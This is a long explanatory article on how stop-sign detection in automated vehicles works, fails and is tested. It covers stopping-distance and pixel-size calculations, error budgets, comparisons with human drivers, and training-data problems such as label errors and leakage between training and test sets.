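# Stop-sign detection in automated vehicles: how machine-learned recognition is tested for safety, how it fails and what regulators require

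## How a car recognises a stop sign and how that can fail

Stop-sign detection software finds stop signs in a car's camera images so that the car can stop where the law requires. Most current systems use a neural network, a program that learns from example images instead of following rules written by a programmer. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, surveyed the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found direct evidence of a windscreen camera that reads traffic signs for at least 13 of them. Researchers who test such systems favour the stop sign because a car that misses one can drive into cross traffic.

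A test of the network alone measures only whether it recognises a stop sign, not whether the car obeys the sign or whether anyone is at risk. A car can fail to stop even when it has recognised the sign, and one that missed the sign can still stop because the car in front did. A car can also run the sign at an empty junction without endangering anyone.

### Who has to stop the car

With driver assistance, a human supervises at all times and must brake if the car does not. An automated driving system does the whole driving task, but only within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and light it was designed for. The engineering body SAE International sorts vehicles into levels from 0 to 5. Automated driving starts at level 3, where the human may look away but must take over when prompted. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is level 2, so it is driver assistance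 despite its name. Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, use an automated driving system.

Driver-assistance systems differ in how they respond to a recognised sign. Some only show an icon on the dashboard. Others make the car react to the sign by itself, and Wang and colleagues give Tesla as an example. In both cases, an attentive driver can still stop if the system misses a sign. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so the same network error is more serious there.

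### From camera image to brakes

A car approaching a stop sign at 30 miles an hour (48 km/h) with a camera that records 25 frames a second moves about half a metre between frames. The software therefore gets about 185 images of the same sign over the last 100 metres. The whole approach is one encounter. Missing the sign in a single frame is routine and less serious than missing it throughout the encounter.

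A sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels, according to *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026), which describes a sign-reading system from the chipmaker Qualcomm. The system's detector reached an average precision of 0.90 on signs larger than 96 by 96 pixels and 0.51 on signs smaller than 32 by 32. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds signs, avoids false detections and places boxes tightly around the signs.

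The detector is a network that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (such as "stop sign") and a confidence score from 0 to 1. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict boxes and classes in a single pass, which makes them fast. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions that may contain an object, then classify each region. They have a reputation for accuracy.

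The software then ignores every box whose score falls below a threshold. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used a threshold of 0.20 for each of the five detectors they compared on stop signs. They warned that this figure suited their scenario and was not a universal safety benchmark. A lower threshold keeps more real signs but also lets more false detections through. A score of 0.9 does not show that nine in ten such detections are correct unless someone has checked that against real data.

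Next, a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object. This is harder for signs than for other cars because a sign's image grows slowly at first and then very fast as the car approaches, while many trackers assume steady motion. On a deliberately difficult test set, the Qualcomm detector working frame by frame had a detection rate (the share of real signs it found) of 73%, and 66% of its detections were real. Two standard trackers removed some false detections but cut the detection rate to 68% and 69%. The tracker that Lazar and colleagues built for the accelerating motion reached 74%, with 71% of detections real, so it recovered a few signs that single frames had missed. However, one of its steps fills gaps between detections, which risked turning brief noise into a false sign. These are Qualcomm's own figures from its own data, and they cover all kinds of traffic signs.

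Some cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Signs have a coating that reflects the laser strongly even in darkness, and the Qualcomm system feeds that signal into the detector along with the image. The back of a sign does not reflect the laser this way, which helps the software discard signs that face the other way.

A car needs to detect stop signs even if its stored map includes them. Vassilev and colleagues point out that maps do not update instantly and that a car's estimate of its own position can drift. Some stop signs also appear without warning, at roadworks or on school buses.

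The software must also work out whether a stop sign applies to the car, since a clearly visible sign may be meant for a parallel service road. Lazar and colleagues use lane geometry from a map to filter out signs away from the drivable area. They also temporarily treat signs more than 100 metres away as irrelevant. A car travelling at 30 metres a second covers that distance in about 3.3 seconds. A final classifier judges whether the sign's content concerns the car's path. If the filter wrongly marks a sign as irrelevant, the software discards a sign that the detector had found.

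The remaining detections go to the planner, the software that computes the car's path and speed. At a stop sign, Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, creates a virtual wall in front of the car rather than simply setting the speed to zero, and the planner has to stop the car short of the wall (*SafePlanner*, 2026). Control software then turns the plan into braking. All this must happen while the sign is still farther away than the car's stopping distance, the distance it covers while the system reacts and then brakes. Many production cars also use sign memory, which keeps a detected sign in force until the car has passed it.

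### A cropped picture is not a street

Much of neural networks' reputation for reading signs comes from an easier task, classifying images already cropped to the sign. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports on a competition that used 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes. The organisers cut the images from about ten hours of daytime video, leaving a margin of roughly 10% around each sign. The winning entry, a committee of neural networks, correctly classified 99.46% of the test images, while 32 human volunteers averaged 98.84%. The best entry on the competition's public leaderboard (GTSRB, *Results*) scored 99.71%.

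*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, distinguishes this task, classification, from detection, which means locating the signs in an image. It also observes that the sign occupies most of the picture in the German benchmark. Because every picture in the benchmark contains a sign, a score of 99.46% does not measure how often a system fails to detect a sign or reports one where none exists, the two errors that matter most for a stop sign.

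Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, were blunt about this: no application needs to classify close-cropped pictures of road signs. A detector has to search for its own box, and it places the box inexactly, so the sign turns up off-centre and with varying amounts of background. Both detectors they ran did worse as the sign shrank in the image, and YOLO gave out well before Faster R-CNN. (Later attacks did fool detectors, so the claim in the title has expired. The distinction has not.)

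In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), a detector of the time found only 30% of unaltered stop signs in full photographs, because many of the signs were far away. Detectors have improved a great deal since then, and the figure can't be used to judge a car on sale in 2026. But the difficulties behind it remain. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (2019) lists several: most signs in street images are small, advertisements and billboards resemble them, and reflections, poor light, damage and obstructions make signs harder to recognise.

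### How the network learns, and why nobody can read its rule

Training starts with images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled it. The network is a long chain of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. For each batch of images, the training program compares the network's boxes with the human ones and measures the error. It then works backwards through the chain to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. After many repetitions, the network draws good boxes on the training images, and it may also do so on new ones if the training data is varied enough. The detectors in the NIST study all learned from COCO, a public collection of labelled everyday photographs.

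Engineers used to choose the features themselves, such as colours, edges and shapes. Stallkamp and colleagues note that convolutional networks, the kind that won their competition, learn features from the raw data instead. That made the networks better at the task but much harder to inspect, because the weights contain no explicit rule that an engineer could check, such as that a stop sign is a red octagon with four white letters. The network learns whatever patterns separate stop signs from everything else in the training images, and these may include the pole or the street corner behind the sign.

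In the German competition, more than 15% of the winning entry's mistakes came from a single diamond-shaped right-of-way sign, in frames so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. People rarely have trouble recognising that sign, because of its shape.

This means carmakers cannot check the network in the ways they usually check software. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed the research and held workshops with Swedish automotive engineers. They found that source-code review and exhaustive coverage testing, both standard for safety-critical car software, do not apply to a network that may have hundreds of millions of weights. Nor could anyone work out in advance when such a network would fail on new images. The main evidence therefore has to come from running the network on many signs in many conditions and counting the errors.

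### Designs with and without a sign detector

Companies divide up sign recognition in different ways. Rodriguez Hervas's *Classifying Traffic Signs and Traffic Lights with SignNet and LightNet DNNs* describes an NVIDIA design in which one network, WaitNet, detects junctions, lights and signs, and a second, SignNet, classifies each sign as one of about 300 American or 200 European types. Engineers can therefore adjust how many signs WaitNet detects, and how many false detections it makes, without affecting how SignNet classifies them.

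Other driving networks go from camera images to a planned path with no separate sign detector. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its older modular code with such a design, and the British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task. Such a network does not have to output the label "stop sign", because the car can stop on the basis of a link, formed in training, between similar scenes and stopping.

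The term "end-to-end", which people use for these networks, is misleading. As Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo, quoted in the article, points out, it describes a way of training in which the error signal runs back through every part, regardless of how many parts there are. Waymo trains its system that way, yet its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network that combines camera, lidar and radar and still outputs explicit objects with their attributes, and a separate onboard layer that checks the planned path. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, presented the same basic arrangement, including the object output.

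If the software lists the objects it detects, engineers can compare the list with the street and count the missed signs. When it outputs only a path, they can see that the car stopped but must guess whether it stopped for the sign or for a van in front. Waymo makes this argument for its own design, in which it has an obvious interest. Understanding AI suggests that the companies on both sides exaggerate their differences, but the point about testing still seems right.

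A compromise is to add a sign output to a driving network that lacks one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time End-to-End Stop Sign and Traffic Light Detection Development and Vehicle Testing*, did this with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and tested it on a 2025 Nissan Leaf. Their addition reports stop signs with a confidence estimate and leaves the original driving outputs unchanged. It therefore shows that the network's internal features contain enough information to find the sign, but not that the planned path depended on that information.

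### What goes wrong

A missed sign is a real stop sign that the system does not detect. Missing it in one frame hardly matters, because at 25 frames a second the next image arrives 40 milliseconds later. If the system misses the sign throughout the approach, the car can enter the junction at full speed, risking a side-on collision.

Late detection is easier to overlook, because a simple count of detected signs records a success even when the car is already too close to stop at the line. The car then either brakes hard and stops in the junction, or its planner cancels the stop and it drives on. Jiang (2026), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, argues that the usual scores don't capture this because they ignore random variation in a detector's output, and proposes measuring the farthest distance at which a system detects an object reliably.

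The detector can also find the sign but mistake it for another kind. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign may slow down but not stop, and it may not slow at all if it mistakes the sign for a speed limit. In the German competition, most algorithms confused signs mainly with others of the same general shape, so the stop sign's octagonal shape should make it somewhat less likely to be misread.

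A false detection occurs when the system reports a stop sign that does not apply to the car, such as one pictured on a billboard or one meant for another road. The car then brakes unnecessarily, which the driver behind has no reason to expect, and a rear-end collision can result. Lowering the detection threshold reduces missed signs but increases false detections, so a carmaker cannot simply lower it until no signs are missed.

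Finally, the car can recognise the sign but handle it wrongly. *SafePlanner* found a case in Apollo where the car stopped near a stop sign and never drove on. After a failed lane change, the software computed a new route, which erased its planning history. The front of the car was already over the stop line, and from that position the software no longer classified the scene as a stop-sign scene. It therefore could not remove the virtual wall, a simulated obstacle that it could clear only in a stop-sign scene, and the car stayed where it was. A better detector would not have prevented this failure.

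Failures after recognition may well be the larger problem. In *Measurement Science for Automated Vehicles*, NIST attributes two thirds of crashes to poor decisions rather than a failure to see the hazard, and expects automated vehicles to face the same difficulty. That figure covers crashes in general, so it doesn't show how often cars run stop signs they have recognised. Measuring that would require the car's internal records, because an outside observer can't tell whether the car missed the sign or recognised it and failed to stop.

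## What the detector must achieve: distance, speed and error rate

To turn "detect stop signs" into a testable requirement, an engineer needs to know how far away the detector must find the sign, how small the sign will look in the image at that distance, and how often the detector may fail.

### How far away the car must find the sign

Vassilev and colleagues at NIST calculate the stopping distance in metres by adding a reaction part and a braking part:

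s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r is the reaction time in seconds, and f is the friction coefficient, which describes how well the tyres grip the road. Dividing by 3.6 converts km/h to metres per second. The 250 (more exactly, about 254) combines that conversion with the strength of gravity. The braking part of the formula squares the speed, so a car going twice as fast needs four times the distance to brake.

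At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, the car travels 13.4 m before the brakes act. On dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.75, it needs another 12.4 m to stop, for a total of 25.8 m. On wet asphalt, with a coefficient of 0.25, braking takes 37.3 m and the total is 50.7 m.

The wet figure is one value in a wide range, because Vassilev and colleagues put the friction coefficient of wet or icy asphalt at 0.1 to 0.6, which gives stopping distances from 29 m to 107 m. Each extra second of reaction time adds 13.4 m at this speed. They use one second for a human driver and cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, with delays of up to 8 seconds in bad cases. At 25 frames a second, software that waits for five more frames before accepting a detection adds 0.2 seconds, or 2.7 m.

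The paper calls the result a "comfortable stop", but the dry-road figure assumes emergency braking. A friction coefficient of 0.75 means that the car slows at over 7 m/s², about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. At a gentle 2.5 m/s² (an assumed value), braking takes 36 m and the total distance is about 49 m, almost as much as the formula gives for a slippery road.

Human drivers brake between these extremes. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Leveraging the Second Strategic Highway Research Program Naturalistic Driving Study* (2017) analyses everyday driving, including approaches to stop signs on fast rural roads. Drivers there first braked about 100 m from the centre of the junction, at an average of 61.7 mph. Stopping over that distance would take steady braking of about 3.8 m/s², or slightly more if they stopped at the line. In a separate analysis of 7,470 recorded approaches,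 Iowa State University's Institute for Transportation found that the distance at which drivers reacted varied by state from 23 to 51 m.

A car that takes one second to react and brakes like the rural drivers must confirm the sign by the time it is about 128 m away. The Qualcomm system described earlier temporarily treats signs more than 100 m away as irrelevant. A car using that system could still stop in time from 61.7 mph, but it would have to brake at more than 5 m/s².

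At the other extreme, *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) describes a campus vehicle limited to about 3 m/s, with a detection distance of roughly 10 m. That distance is ample at such a low speed, because the shuttle need only slow at 0.45 m/s² to stop within it. (The paper prints 0.15, apparently by mistake, since its own formula gives 0.45.)

The car can detect the sign before it has to brake. The student-built car in *Building a Winning Self-Driving Car in Six Months* (2018) detected a stop sign at 30 m but began slowing later, at a point that depended on the maximum deceleration its builders had chosen. The required distance is the shortest distance from the sign at which detection is still useful.

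For Vassilev and colleagues, a detector passes only if its confidence in the sign reaches a set threshold while the car is still farther away than its stopping distance, and does not fall below that threshold as the car approaches. If confidence dips partway through the approach, the car might release the brakes.

### From metres to pixels

A camera does not record metres, so the requirement has to become a size in the image. For an ordinary lens without distortion, the width of a sign in pixels is

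sign width × image width / (2 × distance × tan(half the lens angle))

A common American stop sign is 0.76 m (30 inches) wide. At 50 m, it spans about 25 pixels in a 1,920-pixel-wide image taken through a lens with a 60° field of view, and about 8 pixels if the field of view is 120°. The table applies both formulas to other speeds, assuming a reaction time of one second.

| Speed | Hard stop, dry road (f = 0.75) | Gentle stop (2.5 m/s²) | Sign width at the gentle distance, 60° lens | Same, 120° lens |
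|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 35 pixels | 12 pixels |
| 30 mph | 26 m | 49 m | 26 pixels | 9 pixels |
| 35 mph | 33 m | 65 m | 20 pixels | 7 pixels |
| 45 mph | 48 m | 101 m | 13 pixels | 4 pixels |
| 55 mph | 66 m | 145 m | 9 pixels | 3 pixels |

All but one of these widths are below 32 pixels, where Qualcomm's detector did poorly. The detector did well at 96 pixels, but with the 60° lens a stop sign reaches that width only about 13 m from the car. At 30 mph the car covers that distance in its one-second reaction time, so it would reach the sign before it began to brake.

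A narrower lens makes the sign larger in the image. Through a 30° lens, the same sign is about 54 pixels wide at 50 m, but a sign 4 m to the side leaves the picture when the car is still 15 m away. With the 60° lens, it stays in view until about 7 m. This is one reason for fitting more than one forward camera. Shrinking the image to save computing time makes the sign smaller. Cutting the width from 1,920 pixels to 640 makes the sign as small through the 60° lens as it was at full width through the 120° lens.

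Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how detection of unaltered stop signs falls with distance, as a baseline for a study of attacks. They filmed the signs from the road on sunny days. YOLO v2, already an old detector, detected the sign in every frame within 10 m, in 71% of frames between 10 and 15 m, in 31% between 15 and 20 m, and in none beyond that. Its successor, YOLO v3, detected the sign in every frame between 15 and 20 m and in 80% between 20 and 25 m. Neither performed well enough at long range for a car to stop gently from 30 mph.

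Yet when they fed these detection rates into a driving simulator, the car stopped at the unaltered sign in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph. It could brake from 30 mph in about 15 m, a deceleration of roughly 6 m/s², and its tracker needed detections in only some of the frames. The simulation also made the task easier by dropping each detection at random, independently of the last, so runs of misses tended to be short. On a real road, glare or a parked van can hide the sign for many frames in a row.

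### An error budget

The permitted failure rate should be defined per stop-sign encounter, not per frame. *Auto-calibration Method Using Stop Signs for Urban Autonomous Driving Applications* (2020) records 43 encounters over 12 km of driving on a university campus, with about 34 detections per sign at 12 frames a second. Counting frames would turn those 43 encounters into more than 1,400 apparent successes.

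At that density, a fleet passes a million stop signs in about 280,000 km. The average American vehicle covers about 47 km a day, calculated from the mileage and registration totals in *Traffic Safety Facts 2023*, the annual crash statistics of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). About 6,000 cars driving that distance each day on such a campus would therefore pass a million signs a day. Most roads have fewer stop signs, so a real fleet would need more cars, but still far fewer than a large carmaker sells in a year.

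Suppose that this fleet misses one sign in 100,000 throughout the approach. A detection rate of 99.999% sounds excellent, and it means ten missed signs a day. What that does to people depends on some further assumptions:

- The car drives through the junction every time, because no map, no driver and no car in front makes it stop. That gives 3,650 runs a year.
- Another vehicle is in the way in one run out of 20, or about 183 times a year. This is a guess.
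- Half of those cases end in a collision, because in the other half somebody brakes or swerves in time. This is also a guess, and it leaves about 91 crashes.
- Someone is hurt or dies in 36% of the crashes, which makes 33 a year.

The 36% comes from NHTSA's count of 2023 angle crashes, in which one vehicle hits another from the side. About 0.5% of those crashes were fatal, so the imaginary fleet would have a fatal crash roughly every two years. An older federal study, *Analysis of Fatal Crashes Due to Signal and Stop Sign Violations* (Campbell, Smith and Najm, 2004), found a similar share, with 4.9 fatal crashes per 1,000 that police reported at stop signs in 2000.

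Crashes on fast roads are more severe. The Texas transport department's *Crash Contributing Factors 2024* (2025) lists 3,972 rural crashes in which a driver disregarded a stop sign or light. Of these, 59 (1.5%) were fatal, and about 41% hurt or killed someone. The U.S. Department of Transportation estimates one to three deaths per 100 reported angle crashes at junctions without traffic signals, which would mean one to three deaths a year for this fleet. All these rates exclude crashes not reported to the police, so they overstate the danger of an average collision.

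The least certain number is the chance that another vehicle is in the way when a car runs a stop sign. If that chance is 1%, the fleet has about 7 injury crashes a year, and if it is 20%, the fleet has 132. A carmaker could measure it for the roads in its operational design domain, and the budget is of little use until it does.

An engineer can also start from an acceptable number of crashes and calculate the allowed miss rate. On the original assumptions, one injury crash corresponds to about 110 missed signs, so if a company would accept one such crash a year, its vehicles could miss no more than one sign in 3.3 million. That limit applies to the whole system, including the tracker and the map, so the detector alone may miss signs more often. With driver assistance, the driver also catches some of the misses. If the driver catches nine in ten, the system could miss ten times as many signs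 for the same harm. Separate sections cover the formal hazard analysis that carmakers use to set such targets and the problem of proving that a fleet meets them.

Multiplying averages hides the danger that a fleet can meet its average target and still regularly drive into traffic at one junction. This can happen because missed signs are not spread evenly over the roads. If a branch covers most of a sign, every car in the fleet may miss it every day, and if the junction is busy, the chance of cross traffic is much higher than 5%. Fog adds to the danger because it hides the sign from the car and also makes the car harder for other road users to see.

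### Missed signs against false signs

Lowering the threshold reduces missed signs but increases false stops, so choosing a threshold means deciding how many false stops to accept in order to avoid one missed sign. A high threshold can also delay detection until the car is closer, because distant signs usually get low scores.

False stops can be dangerous because they can cause rear-end crashes. In NHTSA's figures for 2023, about 27% of rear-end crashes injured or killed someone, compared with 36% of angle crashes, the type a missed stop sign can cause. The relative gap is wider for fatal crashes, which made up 0.15% of rear-end crashes and 0.5% of angle crashes. The two errors probably differ most in how often they lead to a crash at all.

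Under the error budget's assumptions, a missed sign has a 0.9% chance of hurting someone. For a false stop, the calculation here assumes that another car is following closely one time in five, and that its driver fails to stop in one of every 50 such cases. Applying the 27% injury share gives a false stop about a 0.1% chance of hurting someone. One missed sign therefore causes as much expected harm as eight or nine false stops. A lower threshold that prevents five missed signs a day would reduce expected harm if it added 20 false stops, but increase it if it added 100.

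The detector also has far more chances to report a false sign than to miss a real one. A car passes at most a few stop signs per kilometre, but its camera produces 90,000 images an hour at 25 frames a second, and any of them can contain a billboard or a red octagon on the side of a van. Even a very low false-detection rate per image can cause frequent unnecessary braking, so the software usually requires the same detection in several frames before acting on it.

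The NIST study shows how a threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing another, without this being obvious. Vassilev and colleagues apply a threshold of 0.20 to each of their five detectors and also require the five scores to average at least 0.75. They chose 0.75 to cut false detections, and argue that moderately confident detectors still contribute to the average, which limits missed signs. But if one detector misses the sign, the other four must average 0.94. If two miss it, the average cannot exceed 0.60, so the sign is rejected even if the other three give the maximum score. The rule therefore reduces false stops but delays detection.

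They also suggest that faster vehicles need a higher threshold than slow ones such as warehouse robots. That would help prevent false stops, which are more dangerous at speed because the vehicle brakes suddenly, but it would also increase the risk of missing signs, since a fast car has less time to wait for a higher score.

A testable requirement combining these figures might be that, on dry roads at up to 35 mph, the system must confirm the sign at least 65 m before the stop line and keep it confirmed, in all but one of 3.3 million encounters. It would also need to limit false stops per million kilometres, because otherwise a car that brakes at every junction would pass.

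### How well people do at stop signs

Human drivers, the natural comparison, often fail to make the complete stop the law requires. They stopped completely in 49.7% of 396 crossings on the rural roads that FHWA studied. They slowed below 3 mph in 65.9% and below 6 mph in 82.3%. With no queue and no cross traffic, the median driver's lowest speed was 4 mph.

Stopping rates look worse in counts taken in towns. Reporters for NBC Connecticut's *Reckless on our Roads* filmed more than 2,300 vehicles at five junctions, where about 24% stopped fully, 71% rolled through slowly and 5.5% did not stop at all. Chicago magazine describes a 1968 study in Berkeley, California, in which 14% of drivers stopped fully when no cross traffic forced them to. It also reports that the researcher John Trinkaus saw the share of full stops at one junction fall from 37% in 1979 to 3% in his final survey. These counts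 cover only a handful of junctions, which were not chosen to represent the country. The highest figure FHWA mentions is 81%, from an experiment in which people drove an instrumented car.

Rolling through a stop sign is a different failure from not seeing it, so a detector that misses one sign in 100,000 is not necessarily thousands of times better than a person. FHWA found that drivers who rolled through spent 74.5% of the time before their slowest point looking along the crossing road, against 39.2% for drivers who stopped completely. The drivers who rolled through had seen the sign and were checking whether they could go without stopping.

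The error budget makes the same point. Apply its assumptions to the 5.5% of Connecticut drivers who didn't stop, and they would cause about 1,400 crashes for every million signs passed. If Americans met just one stop sign every ten miles, that would come to around 450 million crashes a year. Police reported 6.1 million crashes of all kinds in 2023. People evidently run stop signs mostly when the way is clear, whereas a detector's misses have nothing to do with whether a truck is coming. (A robotaxi that misses the sign may still see the truck, but that is a different safeguard.)

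Crash records are a better baseline than compliance rates. Campbell and colleagues counted 13,627 vehicles in fatal crashes at stop signs in 1999 and 2000. The drivers of 21% had failed to obey the sign, and the drivers of 23% had failed to yield. Most of the crashes involved more than one vehicle, so a driver ran the sign in about four in ten crashes, assuming no crash had two such drivers. Police reports sometimes use "failed to obey" and "failed to yield" interchangeably, so the split between them is approximate.

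A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which left out four-way stops, found that in about two thirds of stop-sign crashes the drivers said they had stopped before pulling out in front of someone. Drivers who never stopped caused a smaller share of the crashes but more serious injuries. Some of those who said they had stopped surely hadn't, but even a perfect sign detector would not prevent many of these crashes, because the car also has to judge the gap in traffic.

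Matching human drivers on injuries is a sensible minimum for an automated car, because a system that hurts more people than the drivers it replaces is hard to defend. But the average driver is a low standard, since the crash records include drunk and distracted drivers. Campbell and colleagues link alcohol to 14% of the violating cars and light trucks in fatal two-vehicle crashes where the vehicles' paths crossed, and inattention to about 11%. A sober, attentive driver would be a stricter standard, and probably the one most passengers have in mind.

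Automated vehicles should not learn how to obey stop signs by copying human drivers. *Learning from Human Naturalistic Driving Behavior at Stop Signs for Autonomous Vehicles* reports that many drivers in Los Angeles make "California rolls", slowing down without stopping fully, and proposes using recordings of such driving in automated vehicles. The recordings could help a car predict what other drivers will do, or brake in a way that passengers find natural. But a carmaker that programmed its cars to roll through stop signs would extend an individual driver's illegal habit to every car it sold.

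## Building the training and test data

Developers need two collections of labelled images: a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure how well it does on images it has not seen. The training set largely determines whether a detector can meet a requirement like the one above, and no one can tell whether it does without a good test set. Tesla found that stop signs are a harder subject for both sets than their legally fixed colour, shape and wording suggest.

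### What counts as a stop sign

Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, used stop signs as an example in two talks in 2020. He gave the first in February at the ScaledML conference, according to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, and the second in June at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference.

*Workshop on Scalability in Autonomous Driving* (2020), a blog post about the June talk, lists some of his cases. Foliage covered some signs, and road workers held others. Some hung on a barrier and applied only while it was closed. One kind stood straight ahead of the driver but applied only to the lane turning left, while the main road curved right. Roboflow (2020), which sells computer-vision tools, adds signs on school buses in its account of the talk. Some American stop signs also exempt drivers turning right, with a plate that reads "except right turn".

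More pictures of signs behind leaves will help a network find them, but other cases need more detailed labels. A stop sign on a barrier can be clearly visible whether the barrier is open or closed, but it means stop only when the barrier is closed, so the label has to record whether the sign is in force. For an exemption plate, the software must read small text below the octagon, and for a left-turn lane it must work out which lane the sign belongs to. A network can learn none of this from boxes labelled only "stop sign". UC San Diego's *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset*, a collection of American signs, goes a little further by also recording whether something covers the sign and whether the sign stands on a side road.

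Tesla split up its test set in a similar way. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (2020), a set of notes on the February talk, describes separate stop-sign tests for heavy rain or snow, heavily covered signs and tilted signs. A single average can hide a problem in one of these groups. Suppose a test set has 10,000 signs, 100 of them mostly covered. A detector that misses 50 of the covered signs and 10 of the others scores 99.4%. An updated version that misses 55 covered signs and 5 others gets the same score, although it is worse at detecting covered signs.

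### How cars send back hard cases

Random recording yields few images of unusual signs. Karpathy's example, as Electrek reported, was a stop sign behind foliage. To find more, engineers train a rough classifier on a few such images and send it to customers' cars, where it runs in the background and uploads images it scores as likely to show such a sign. People discard the mistakes and label the real signs. The engineers then retrain the detector, test it and repeat the process.

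Karpathy gave figures for this loop, covering all kinds of objects, in a 2021 talk. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla repeated the loop seven times in "shadow mode", in which a new network runs in customers' cars without controlling them. This produced one million ten-second videos with six billion labelled objects. That is 6,000 labels per video, far too many to draw by hand, and Karpathy stressed automatic labelling. Labelling software can identify a sign easily in frames recorded close to it, then carry the label back to earlier frames in which the sign was only a few pixels wide.

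The loop collects only the failures that something flags. If leaves cover a sign so thoroughly that the classifier finds no trace of it, the classifier doesn't trigger an upload. The driver may still reveal the miss by stopping where the network reported no sign. The loop is therefore least likely to find the most dangerous cases, in which both the network and the driver miss the sign.

Companies have published little about how they run such loops in 2025 and 2026. Tesla's vice-president of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, says in a profile on CEO Interviews that the company's end-to-end network uses only cameras. Such a network can learn from recordings of people driving, without anyone drawing a box around each sign, but the recordings still have to include the rare signs. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives slightly more detail, from interviews with ten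 engineers at one carmaker. One said the team avoids collecting and labelling more data like what it already has.

### Errors in the labels

Human labels contain mistakes, and *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* is unusual in measuring them. Fifteen trained annotators corrected boxes proposed by software and added any missing sign more than 10 pixels across on its shorter side. A second annotator then checked 5,000 images containing 26,000 signs. The first pass had missed 0.89% of the signs, most of them very small, and 2.45% of its boxes contained no sign. Another person later chose each sign's class and could remove these false boxes.

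A missing label in the training data trains the network to treat a real sign as background. In the test data, a detector that finds the unlabelled sign is scored as making a false detection, and if it misses the sign, the miss isn't counted. An error rate of 0.89% is about one sign in 112, while the error budget in the previous section allowed one missed sign in 3.3 million encounters. Labels of this quality can't confirm such a low rate unless people recheck every disagreement between detector and label and also search for signs that both missed.

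Through a 120° lens, a stop sign is only about 9 pixels wide at the distance a car needs to stop gently from 30 mph, so annotators following the 10-pixel limit could leave it unlabelled.

Labels can also go out of date. Karpathy said in June that Tesla's labelling instructions "are changing all the time". If a company first counts signs on open barriers as stop signs and later decides not to, it must relabel the old pictures, or the network will learn from contradictory examples.

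### When the same sign is in both sets

A test set is only useful if its images are new to the network. Engineers call overlap or close resemblance between training and test images leakage. Leakage happens easily with video because a car's camera records the same sign many times on one approach.

Suppose a developer has 30 frames of each of 100 stop signs and randomly picks 900 of the 3,000 frames for testing. On average, 21 frames of each sign go into training, and every sign will almost certainly be represented there. Suppose also that the network detects a sign in 99% of frames if it has trained on other frames of that sign, but in only 90% if the sign is new. It would then miss the sign in 9 of the 900 test frames. If the developer had instead held back every frame of 30 signs, the network would have missed 90 of 900. The second result is a better estimate of how the network would perform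 on streets the car has never driven.

One of the engineers whom Babu and colleagues interviewed had made this mistake, pooling the images from all vehicles and splitting them 70/30 at random. Everyone in the study who prepared data or built and tested models had run into leakage. Those who encountered it at work said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, long before production. Leakage often showed up as a suspiciously good score, especially in situations for which the team had little data.

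Keeping all frames of a sign in the same set, as Stallkamp and colleagues did in the German benchmark, removes the worst overlap between training and test data. Some overlap remains because two signs at one junction have the same houses and poles around them. One engineer found recordings of the same place, taken from opposite directions, in both the training and test sets. The carmaker's engineers therefore group images by time and GPS position, and use a pre-trained network to look for near-identical pictures. One recommended a fixed test set from entirely different places. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) notes that Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes, keeps all images from a city in the same set.

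*Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) proposes checking an existing split by deliberately leaking more images and measuring the change in score. On a clean split, 10–20% deliberate leakage raised the score sharply, while on a split that already leaked, further leakage never raised it by more than 5%. The method found a leak in one split that contained no duplicate images. A small rise suggests a leak but doesn't prove one, because the detector may already perform well on new signs.

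Testing many versions on the same images causes a slower kind of leakage. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns* points out that each result gives the developers some information about the test set, and that the final score can become unreliable even if they choose the right version. A team runs this risk if it retrains seven times and keeps the version that scores best, or if it adds a junction's failures to the training data while leaving the same junction in the test set.

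(For a robotaxi that drives the same streets every day, a score on familiar signs does mean something. But a road crew can put up a new one overnight.)

### Public datasets and an old record

Carmakers keep most of their data secret, so published research relies on a few public datasets. The German benchmark and LISA contain only road signs. COCO (2017) covers 80 kinds of everyday objects. Its class list, as given in a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, includes "stop sign" but no other road sign. A detector trained only on COCO therefore cannot report a yield sign and will either miss it or label it as something else.

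| Dataset | Where | Images | Classes | Kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
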